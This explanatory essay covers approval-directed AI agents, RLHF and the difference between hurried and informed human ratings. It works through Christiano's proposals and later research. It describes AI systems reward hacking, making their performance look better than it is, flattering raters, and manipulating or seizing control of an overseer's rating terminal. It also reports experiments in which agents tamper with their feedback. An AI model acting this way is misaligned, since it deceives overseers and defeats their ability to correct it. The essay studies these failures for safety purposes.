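# Approval-directed agents and the requirement that overseer approval be informed

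## What it means to train an AI on human approval

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly. The overseer is the person, possibly with AI helpers, whose judgment guides the agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such agents in 2014, using the rating the overseer would give after considering the action at length. Developers have since trained most leading AI assistants partly on ratings from people, many of them paid contractors. The training procedure runs equally well on ratings from someone who has studied a question for a week and someone who has glanced at it, but the resulting systems may behave very differently.

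### Reward, outcomes and actions

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings widely. After many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. The designer specifies only the reward, and the agent learns this rule through training.

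This works well when the score captures what the designer wants. When it doesn't, the agent can engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

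Suppose Anna needs a used car and hands the search to an AI agent, which reads listings, writes to sellers and can make offers. One way to train the agent is to reward an outcome, such as low recorded running costs over the following year. Anything that keeps the recorded costs low then earns reward, including talking Anna into putting off repairs. The alternative is for Anna to rate actions. The agent proposes an offer of £4,000 for an estate car, she scores the proposal from 0 to 10, and training steers the agent towards proposals she scores highly. She still considers consequences when she scores, but a plan to talk her out of repairs now gets a low score if she recognises it. Her mistakes also affect the scores, so she may reject a bargain or approve a bad deal.

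### Three kinds of approval

The blue estate has a low price and attractive photographs. Anna looks at the listing for twenty seconds on a tram and gives the proposal a 9. Her 9 is an example of elicited approval, which is the rating a person actually gives with the time and information they have.

That evening she might have remembered that the boot must hold a pram and that her street has only short parking bays. She would then have given the same listing a 6. Her considered approval is the rating she would give after enough thought, in this case 6.

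Meanwhile the agent has read the car's service history, in which a garage noted water damage. Anna would give a 1 if she had that document and time to consider it. Informed approval means considered approval from someone who has the relevant evidence, including what the agent knows about its action.

Only the 9 is ever recorded in a database. The 6 and the 1 are what Anna would say in circumstances that never arose. An agent can still aim at them, just as a good secretary declines a meeting that the employer would regret accepting.

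Philosophers such as Gabriel similarly distinguish revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, from informed preferences, which the person would have if they were rational and knew the facts. Revealed preferences are a poor guide when people choose in ignorance, act from addiction, or have learned to expect little from life. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that efforts to align AI systems nonetheless tend to rely on revealed preferences, such as those shown by what people click. Informed preferences are free of errors of fact and reasoning, but they can still be immoral, and so can informed approval. Anna might have every document and still want the agent to cheat the seller.

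### Four things "informed" can require

The most obvious thing a rater can lack is time to think. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that raters have biases they would not endorse on deeper reflection. Its main example is length. Raters value informative answers, which tend to be long, and a tired rater may fall back on the rule that longer is better, so training ends up favouring length for its own sake. The paper also suggests that people's preference for responses that match their own beliefs may contribute to sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

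More time on the tram would not have shown Anna the water damage. She needed more evidence about the situation. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, observe that earlier analyses of training on human feedback assumed that evaluators see everything relevant. They modelled evaluators who see only part, and proved that under certain conditions training is guaranteed to produce an agent that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to make a good impression, or does both. A car seller might do the first by disconnecting a warning light and the second by paying for a showy polish. They also found that when the designer knows exactly what the evaluator can't see, correcting for it sometimes works, and the feedback then determines what the person values, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, the person's values remain ambiguous however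 the designer interprets the feedback.

Requiring the overseer to know what the agent knows is a narrower demand, but harder to meet. Here, an agent "knows" something only in the sense that the information shaped its output. Anna could have every document about the car and still not see that the agent picked it because of a pattern across thousands of past sales. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a standard very close to informed approval, under which feedback on a single output should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons the system produced it and had unlimited ability to reflect. The paper concedes that some reasons may be hard to explain because they rest on statistical patterns with no short description in ordinary language. In such a case, the agent might not be able to give Anna an explanation she could use.

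Evaluators need help when they have all the evidence but cannot digest it. The DeepMind paper describes a hypothetical AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one. A second AI that hunts for flaws could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines fail to do what the client wanted. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for such ways of supervising AI on tasks where good human judgment is expensive or beyond an unaided person.

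Help is a way to meet the other three requirements. A mechanic saves Anna time, finds evidence and can ask why the agent chose this car, but can also end up deciding for her. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts, which made them more accurate. However, they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. The form of the help therefore affects whether a rating reflects the rater's judgment or the assistant's.

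### From ratings to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a system in three steps. It usually starts with a language model that can already answer questions.

Developers first collect ratings by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because raters only compare it with the other response.

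The second step fits a reward model, a model that learns to predict human ratings and whose predictions then serve as the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score the reward model assigns to each. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either response. If one response scores a point higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made.

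In the third step the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their responses have moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the standard arrangement one prompt and one response make up a whole episode, and the score attaches to the response as a whole. This resembles Anna rating a proposal: the reward follows from a judgment of the action, without waiting to see what it leads to.

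Anna, though, takes no part in the third step. The reward model scores responses in her place, and training strongly reinforces responses that it overrates. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the score keeps rising while quality by other measures peaks and then declines, for instance because responses become long and confident without becoming more helpful. In a 2022 experiment that the textbook reproduces, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped showing up on the second. This test can reveal faults specific to one reward model, but not a mistake that the raters in both halves share, because both reward models will have learned it.

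### Fitting the ratings given, or predicting better ones

Suppose a hundred people compare the blue estate with a grey hatchback that is mechanically sound but badly photographed. Going by the listings, 80 choose the estate, so the formula puts its score above the hatchback's by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Suppose only 10 of the same people would choose the estate if they had the service history and an evening to think. Its score should then be about 2.2 below the hatchback's. Asking ten thousand more people to judge from the listings would make the first figure more precise but no closer to the second. An agent trained on the first figure will get good at buying cars that look good in photographs, even if they are water-damaged.

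The theory behind RLHF can obscure systematic errors in human approval. A statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats ratings as noisy, partial observations of an underlying utility function, a measure of what people actually want. If the noise were random, enough data would average it out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common model of human choice assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones and that their lapses are random. But psychologists have found that people are systematically swayed by how a choice is framed, anchor on the first number they see, and misjudge small probabilities. Averaging doesn't remove these errors, so the reward model learns them as preferences.

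A system that predicted informed approval would treat Anna's 9 as evidence of what she would say in better conditions, whereas an ordinary reward model treats it as the answer. This requires an account of how hurried ratings differ from careful ones. Gabriel calls this a "corrective lens" on observed preferences, and accepts that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. The ratings alone cannot provide this account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even with a bias towards simpler explanations, the same choices fit both a person who pursues certain preferences and a person who holds the opposite preferences and acts against them.

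A good reason to fit the ratings people gave is that anyone can check a reward model against them, which isn't possible with a forecast of what Anna would say after unlimited reflection. Whoever designs the correction to her ratings also gains the power to overrule her. It is less presumptuous to improve the conditions under which she rates. If Anna gets the service history, an evening to think and a mechanic's advice before she gives a score, then fitting that score comes close to predicting her informed approval, with less guesswork. Each such rating costs much more, so developers may collect only a few or none.

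### Four questions to ask of any project

A developer can say it is training an AI to follow people's considered judgment and then train it to match their quick ratings, so readers can learn little about the training from the description alone. Answering four questions shows what the developer did in a given case.

1. What target did the designers state? They may have aimed at what people would endorse on reflection, at what an informed expert would say, or simply at what their raters prefer.
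2. What signal did they measure? It may have been a click, a score, a choice between two responses or a written criticism.
3. What did the raters have to go on? This covers all four requirements: their time, their evidence, their view of what the agent knew, and any help they received.
4. What did the designers do about any gap between target and signal? They can give raters better conditions, model the raters' errors, or leave the gap alone. The penalty for drifting from the starting model belongs here as well, though it only limits how far training can exploit a mistaken rating, and the mistake stays in the reward.

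## The 2014 proposal: act as the overseer would rate after long thought

On 1 December 2014, Christiano published a blog post about a human named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* reproduces the text. In most work on AI safety at the time, researchers assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals and studied how to make those goals agreeable to people. Christiano offered approval-directed agents as an alternative.

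### Hugh, Arthur and the hypothetical rating

For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length". It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\,]$$

Here $R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give action $a$ after long consideration. The formula uses an expectation because Arthur is usually unsure what rating Hugh would give.

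Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. Arthur can do this without simulating Hugh's brain, just as a person can guess which restaurant a friend would choose without a complete model of the friend's mind.

Because the thinking is hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can spend longer on each decision than a real person could. He can also judge decisions in fine detail. For example, a chess program chooses which lines of play to explore before it chooses a move, and Hugh could in principle rate each of those choices. Christiano also allowed the imagined Hugh powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

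The proposal limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, so Arthur can miss good moves that an ideal chess program would play, including ones Hugh would never understand. Christiano put the limit at the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. If Hugh would come to admire a sacrifice after a day's analysis, but Arthur can't predict this, Arthur won't play it. If Arthur could see the point of the sacrifice but Hugh never would, Arthur still won't play it, because Hugh's predicted rating is low.

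This sets an upper limit on the quality of a decision but no lower limit. Under the rule as written, Arthur's own assessment of a move affects its choice only through its forecast of Hugh's rating. Arthur would therefore play a move it could recognise as a blunder if it expected Hugh to rate that move highest.

Long thought also can't make up for missing knowledge. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) revives Christiano's proposal while rejecting IDA, his later scheme for building such agents. It describes a hypothetical AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers an experiment in terms its human supervisor doesn't understand. A learned imitation of that supervisor can't evaluate the plan either. Considering the plan "at length" would help here only if Hugh studied the subject as well as reflecting on it.

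### Three ways to define approval

Turning the rule into a program requires specifying what "approval" refers to. Christiano set aside the question of how to build an intelligent machine and assumed that a black box supplied the intelligence. He considered three such boxes, from the easiest to work with to the hardest.

In the easiest case, the programmer has a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks it how Hugh, the overseer, would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to decide. The program repeats the question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A programmer who wants a stronger overseer only has to describe one in the question.

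This wording requires more than the original rule. The few hours make Hugh's approval considered, and the clause about the situation makes it close to informed. The question doesn't require Hugh to know what Arthur knows about its own action. Christiano raised that separately, among details he called "illustrative at best". Hugh might want to understand what Arthur was thinking and why. He could do so with enough time and resources, by exchanging notes with other instances of himself, or by approving only changes to Arthur's thinking that he could follow. The case where an agent knows more about its own output than its overseer does became a separate research problem in 2016.

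A box at the opposite extreme accepts only exact mathematical statements, such as whether a given algorithm returns a given output. Using it requires a mathematical definition of Hugh's approval. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) had attempted a similar definition for an AI's goals. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. The paper's definition posits an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and bases the AI's goals on whatever values the emulation eventually settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and in 2014 he was still hesitant about definitions of this kind.

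One reason was that very long reflection might change the person doing it. Someone who thought for long enough, or who found himself inside a thought experiment, might lose interest in the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. His rating would be carefully considered, but the original Hugh might reject it. Christiano expected neither values nor beliefs to drift far in a few hours, and suggested specifying that Hugh spend them at his desk under normal conditions. He thought the move to more exotic overseers should be gradual, because small changes are easier to predict and capable AI assistants could help with each one. The period of reflection therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. An evening's thought would have improved Anna's verdict on the blue estate, but after a million years she might judge it by different values.

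The third box learns from inputs labelled with their correct outputs and predicts the output for a new input. At each time $T$, Arthur takes the action $a$ with the highest predicted $\text{approval}_T(a)$. Hugh may enter a value for any action at any time, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its predictions.

Nothing in these examples corresponds to "a few hours" or "understood the current situation". Christiano recognised that a clever enough Arthur would learn that approval refers to whatever Hugh will later enter. The target is now elicited approval instead of a hypothetical rating. Arthur learns to predict the ratings Hugh enters, whether Hugh studies each action for a day first or types the numbers on a tram.

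Christiano was less comfortable with this version and did not want to use it where the stakes were high. He suggested giving the learner facts about approval as well as the example values, which would move the approach partway back towards an explicit definition. Such facts could restore the requirement that Hugh be informed, though the post didn't list any.

### The bridge

A well-informed Hugh can still give ratings that lead Arthur to act badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. If the bridge is sound, the best action is to drive, and if it isn't, the best action is to stay off. The expected ratings are then:

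$$\text{drive: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

$$\text{stay off: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

Arthur drives, although a slightly quicker journey is not nearly worth a 1% chance of death. Hugh has made no factual error, and in each case he gives the 1 to the action that turns out best. But on his scale a needless detour is as wrong as a fatal crossing, so Arthur takes the action most likely to be right, regardless of how bad the outcome would be if it were wrong.

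Christiano gave two remedies, which the Arbital copy preserves. Hugh can rate risky behaviour badly, so that driving across earns a high score only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He then gives a 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur could know beforehand. If the bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing, that action is to stay off it, even if Hugh knows it would have held.

Alternatively, Hugh can make his ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a fatal one and 0.995 for a detour. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. If Hugh gave the detour 0.95, Arthur would cross. The penalty for the detour has to be less than a hundredth of the gap between the ratings for a safe crossing and a fatal one, because the chance of collapse is one in a hundred.

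Christiano thought Hugh should probably both penalise risky behaviour and rate by outcomes. To penalise risky behaviour, Hugh has to know something about Arthur as well as the bridge, such as whether Arthur checked the supports or took a gamble. Rating by outcomes requires less insight into Arthur's reasoning, but Hugh has to get the proportions right. Christiano noted that the job is easier when Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

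Arthur would simply follow Hugh's instructions if it could predict his answer exactly. The numbers between 0 and 1 are for cases in which Arthur is uncertain.

### Would Arthur manipulate Hugh?

An agent that seeks high ratings might get them by influencing the rater. Christiano compared the version of Arthur that learns from examples with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. Both would discover that their scores depend on what somebody enters, but Christiano wrote that Arthur would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

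Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, disputed this on the forum LessWrong. He thought Arthur looked like AIXI with a time horizon of one step, an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Such an agent would still seize the terminal where Hugh enters ratings if a single action were enough. It might also show Hugh an argument that made him adopt alien values and approve of everything Arthur did. A single action could also start a long process, such as a network attack that disabled the terminal and then took as long as necessary to gain control of it.

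Christiano agreed that learning from examples was much weaker than his other definitions. But he distinguished two ways in which an action can affect its rating. Arthur's choice determines which action Hugh is rating, and it can also change how Hugh rates. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, whereas Arthur ignores the second when it compares actions. Arthur can do this because Hugh also rates actions that Arthur did not take.

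He illustrated this with an action X that raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 above X. Suppose Hugh would normally rate X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. Taking X would raise its rating to 0.7, so a one-step reward maximiser would take X. But Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state. Hugh rates Y higher both in his normal state (0.6 to 0.5) and after X has inflated his ratings (0.8 to 0.7), so Arthur takes Y.

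Wei Dai's example of the persuasive argument is harder, because manipulation there reverses Hugh's preferences. Christiano reduced it to a choice between NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which manipulates Hugh. Four ratings matter. He left them without numbers, but they might be these:

| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0 |
| Manipulated Hugh | 0 | 1 |

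A one-step reward maximiser compares the ratings it would actually receive. NULL leaves Hugh as he is and earns 0.9, while HACK produces the manipulated Hugh and earns 1, so it hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability $p$ that it will hack, and uses that same probability to evaluate both actions:

$$\text{NULL: } 0.9\,(1-p) + 0 \times p$$

$$\text{HACK: } 0 \times (1-p) + 1 \times p$$

HACK scores higher only if $p > 0.9\,(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed about 47%. The formula in Christiano's comment seems to swap the two probabilities, multiplying the unmanipulated Hugh's ratings by the chance of a hack. With these numbers, that version would make Arthur hack only when $p$ was below about 53%, which contradicts Christiano's conclusion that Arthur hacks if the probability is high enough.

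The probability $p$ is Arthur's forecast of its own behaviour, so it can be self-fulfilling. Arthur leaves Hugh alone if it expects to, and manipulates him if it is confident that it will. Christiano said it was hard to know which would happen and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine the outcome. His original claim was therefore too strong. Arthur lacks the reward maximiser's standing reason to manipulate Hugh, but it could still do so because it expects to.

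Christiano placed more weight on two other protections: making each action too small to contain a whole attack, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* relies on a similar idea from the researcher Abram Demski, in which the current human evaluates each plan, so a plan to brainwash that human generally scores badly. An AI might need billions or trillions of these evaluations, so a learned substitute would have to make them in the person's place. The essay leaves open what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's.

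Smaller actions are harder for Hugh to rate in an informed way, because he has to know more about the plan they belong to. Another LessWrong reader objected that people don't approve of actions in isolation. If Arthur proposes to move its foot a little, hours of thought about the movement won't tell Hugh much, even if it is the first step towards releasing a deadly virus. Christiano agreed that Hugh must consider how well actions serve his goals.

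Six years later, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea of rating actions the agent doesn't take into a training method. At each step, their agent independently draws two actions from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training uses only that rating. If the action it carries out distorts the feedback by an amount $c$, the agent sees

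$$\tilde{\delta}(s,k) = \delta(s,k) + c$$

where $s$ is the situation, $k$ is the action it asked about and $\delta$ is the true rating. Because the agent drew $k$ separately, $c$ doesn't favour any particular $k$. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average training update is then the same as it would be without the distortion.

Christiano's action X is a distortion of this kind, with $c = 0.2$, but HACK isn't, because it raises its own rating and lowers NULL's. The proof excludes such "self-aggrandizing actions", which increase the feedback the agent sees when it asks about them. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose them. Similarly, Arthur leaves Hugh alone as long as $p$ stays low.

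The experiments used a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the agent's feedback, so it could change its score by pushing or throwing a block. A standard reinforcement learner tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. An agent trained to maximise immediate approval of the action it had just taken tampered in 18%. When the agent instead asked for approval of a separately drawn action, tampering fell to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained on rewards it could not alter. With a different learning algorithm, the same change reduced tampering from 26% to 19%. Correcting for the agent asking about some actions more often than others reduced it further, to 12%.

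In these experiments, the approval came from a neural network already trained on the true rewards, not from a human, so the overseer understood the task from the start. The theory also assumes a user who knows the environment well enough to rate actions accurately. Uesato and colleagues left for future work how to get such ratings from people. They warned that their method could make these ratings harder to get, because the rater has to imagine the consequences of an action that was never taken.

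### What happens if Hugh is careless

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". An agent with slightly wrong goals may work against its users and hide the problem from them. But if Hugh, the overseer, felt apathetic and evaluated actions only superficially, Christiano expected Arthur, the approval-directed agent, to become lackadaisical rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. He thought Hugh would soon notice. He also argued that if Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem would be that some of its intelligence went unused.

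On this view, informed approval matters more for the quality of the agent's work than for safety. If Hugh, the overseer, pays little attention, the agent serves him poorly, and he can fix that by trial and error.

The argument is convincing if a careless Hugh gives everything a 0.5, because Arthur then has no reason to prefer any action. But a superficial rater often has strong opinions based on appearances, as Anna did when she gave the water-damaged car a 9. Arthur then looks for whatever appears best. Suppose Hugh mistakes one action in a hundred for an excellent one, and rates it higher than any action he understands. If Arthur chooses between two actions, the chance that Hugh has misjudged at least one of them this way is about 2%. If it chooses among a thousand, the chance is above 99.99%, and Arthur picks a misjudged action whenever there is one. A more capable Arthur can consider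 more actions and predict Hugh's mistakes more accurately, so extra intelligence may do more harm than Christiano allowed.

In a passage on Arthur's internal decisions, Christiano acknowledged that Hugh might give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. Taking them wouldn't make Arthur hostile. Many of the actions would merely be useless, but some could be harmful, and Hugh might not notice quickly. Christiano made an exception for cases where Hugh deliberately approves of concealment, but Hugh could also approve of it by accident if he were in a hurry.

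A LessWrong reader imagined an extreme case of the problem, in which a computer describes every possible action to a simulated Hugh, who turns a dial to show his approval. The search would eventually find a description that brainwashed him. Someone replied that the harm would come from Hugh reading the description, so carrying out the action might do no damage. But they conceded that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh judges poorly, and said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes them.

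Christiano also considered what would happen if Hugh specified the wrong overseer. A rational impostor would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would find the error and fix it. Christiano thought a botched description of Hugh was unlikely to pick out another intelligent being by accident, but he saw more risk in learning from examples, because someone else might enter the ratings. Arthur acts on the ratings it expects, so fraudulent ratings could influence it before anyone typed them. In the worst case, that influence would give the fraudster access to the terminal in the first place.

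### Approving of the agent's reasoning

To address the problem of misunderstood actions, Christiano proposed applying the rule inside the agent as well. Arthur has to make many internal decisions to predict Hugh's ratings, such as which calculation to run next. With internal approval-direction, Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. If Arthur instead chose calculations because they led to better predictions, part of Arthur would be pursuing a goal.

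Suppose Hugh would mistakenly give a 1 to some harmful action. An agent that simply maximises his ratings has a reason to look for that action. An internally approval-directed agent would first have to decide to "search for actions that Hugh overrates", and Hugh would presumably give that search a low rating. Christiano therefore expected such an agent not to try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings.

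The rule can't govern every operation. A processor moves data because the next instruction specifies it, and checking whether Hugh approves would itself require moving data, leading to an infinite regress. Christiano replied that goal-directed systems have the same limit. At the lowest level, both kinds of system rely on simple instructions and rules of thumb that someone selected because they tend to produce the right overall behaviour.

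He gave a small example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a rule of thumb that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he would choose and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to choose a method or to decide when to ask him for more labels.

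One LessWrong reader reasonably objected that internal approval-direction seemed to move Hugh's errors down one level rather than avoid them. A programmer can easily judge a choice between two familiar methods, but a powerful Arthur might take billions of internal steps, many of them meaningless to Hugh on their own. Hugh would have to recognise from these steps when Arthur was searching for his mistakes. Internal approval-direction thus removes one danger of uninformed ratings only if Hugh understands Arthur's reasoning, which is the most demanding part of being informed. Christiano thought the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

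### The section Christiano retracted

In the original post, Christiano argued that black-box search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. In this approach, developers test many possible agents and select those that behave well, with little insight into how they work. He gave three reasons. First, data on approval would be scarce. Second, developers would have no control over the agent's internal behaviour, which the search would probably shape to maximise whatever measure of approval they had used. Third, an agent that earned high reported approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them reliably pursue it.

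By 2016 he had added a note to the post saying that he no longer agreed with the section's conclusions. He now thought that approval-directed agents could probably be produced by powerful black-box search or by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. His main priority was to make this work or to understand exactly what prevented it. The Arbital copy of the post does not include the note.

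A second note revised his discussion of how to define approval. He now believed that approval-direction could work for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, and that these systems most resembled the box that learns from examples. In 2014 he had said he would not use that version, in which Arthur learns from whatever ratings Hugh enters, in a high-stakes setting.

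## The follow-up posts: real reviewers helped by other AI systems

In the 2014 proposal, Hugh's long deliberation existed only in Arthur's predictions. About a year later, Christiano described a system in which a real person reviews some of the agent's actions with help from other AI systems, an idea he had mentioned soon after the original post. In the comments on *Recent AI safety work*, he explained that an overseer can use the agent's help to decide what to approve, so the agent maximises the approval of the overseer and agent working together. He wrote that with unlimited computing power, the result would be like an emulation of the overseer with infinite time.

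Christiano developed the idea on his blog in late 2015. A survey of alignment problems by Taylor (2016) dates *Abstract approval-direction* to 28 November. *Concrete approval-directed agents* and *Act based agents* had both appeared by 31 December, when Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted Christiano using the new term "act-based". *In defense of maximization* probably dates from around 19 September 2015, the date of a post beside it in the list on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, although the list isn't strictly chronological.

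### How much the overseer has to know

*Abstract approval-direction* restates the 2014 rule. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, the extent to which its human operator would consider $a$ good "upon reflection". Christiano then considered how much reflection this requires.

Christiano compared judging an action with judging a whole possible future by how much one would like it upon reflection. Such a future may span billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To evaluate it, a person would probably have to learn more than humanity knows, become radically wiser, and settle every open question about what kind of society to live in. Judging an action requires less. Christiano wrote that to guide an AI's behaviour well enough, he would need to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more".

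His example is an AI choosing between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in A, and that the overseer rates each box by how likely she thinks it is to hold the diamond. The AI's choice then depends on what she knows:

| What the overseer knows | Rating the AI expects for A | Rating the AI expects for B | AI's choice |
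|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the AI knows | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| Which box holds the diamond | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | A |
| Less than the AI, and she thinks B is 60% likely | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |

An overseer who has looked inside both boxes doesn't help the AI find the diamond, because the AI can't predict what she saw. But if she knows less than the AI, it may choose the box that its own evidence counts against. As long as she has at least as much evidence as the AI and thinks for at least as long, predicting her verdict is as good as predicting where the diamond is.

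Extra knowledge is harmless here because a mistake is equally bad whichever box the AI picks. In the 2014 bridge example, crossing a bridge that collapsed would be fatal, while avoiding a sound one only meant a detour, so Hugh's extra knowledge was harmful. An overseer who knew only what Arthur knew would have seen the 1% risk of collapse and preferred the detour.

This standard matches informed approval, including the requirement that the overseer know what the agent knows. In the diamond case, the overseer needs to learn only a single probability, but an agent that has learned from thousands of car sales could know far more than a person can absorb. One key question Christiano listed is whether AI assistants can help people understand everything their AI systems "understand".

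If people helped by AI systems can carry out the reflection, developers can ask them to judge some of the agent's actions and train the agent on those judgments as labelled examples. Christiano thought this turned a very speculative scheme into "something we could literally build today". The imagined Hugh could spend as long as the programmer specified, but Christiano now had in mind relatively short interactions between people and AI systems, lasting perhaps a week. He called it "a big open question" whether these would leave the overseer well enough informed.

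Christiano also expected an informed overseer to keep the agent corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. Suppose an AI is considering taking its user's brain apart to learn everything stored there. The user should approve only if the AI has good reason to be confident and the case is urgent enough, which are the conditions under which Christiano would want an AI to do something so drastic. An agent told to shut down may believe it would do more good by running. It will still shut down if the user would reward that, and any exceptions the user makes will reflect what the agent knows.

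### Reviewing a random few actions

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure that programmers could have written in 2015, given good enough learning algorithms. In outline, the system takes most of its actions without review and sends a random few to a human overseer, who scores them from −1 to 1. In the detailed version, one learner, A, proposes actions, and a second, B, decides whether to challenge them.

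1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system takes it and moves on.
2. Otherwise, the system asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the overseer examines the proposal. She can start any number of further approval-directed agents to help her. These helpers skip the 99% shortcut, so B can challenge any of their actions.
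4. She gives A a score of 1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one. B gets 1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
5. The system drops the proposal and asks A for another.

Suppose Anna's car-buying agent works this way. A proposes offering £4,000 for the blue estate, and B challenges this. One helper reads the service history and finds the garage's note about water damage, and another checks that the note is about the same car. Anna scores the proposal −1. This is elicited approval, since she really gives the score, but it is much closer to her informed approval than the 9 she gave on the tram. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the general method as chaining approval-directed agents in a hierarchy, which makes the approvals of the human at the top more accurate.

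The procedure uses little of the overseer's time. If the system takes 100,000 actions, about 1,000 reach B, and if B challenges one in twenty of those, the overseer reviews 50. Training still makes A choose every action as though it will be scored. A proposes each action before the system decides whether to check it, so A can't limit its bad proposals to the 99% that go unchecked.

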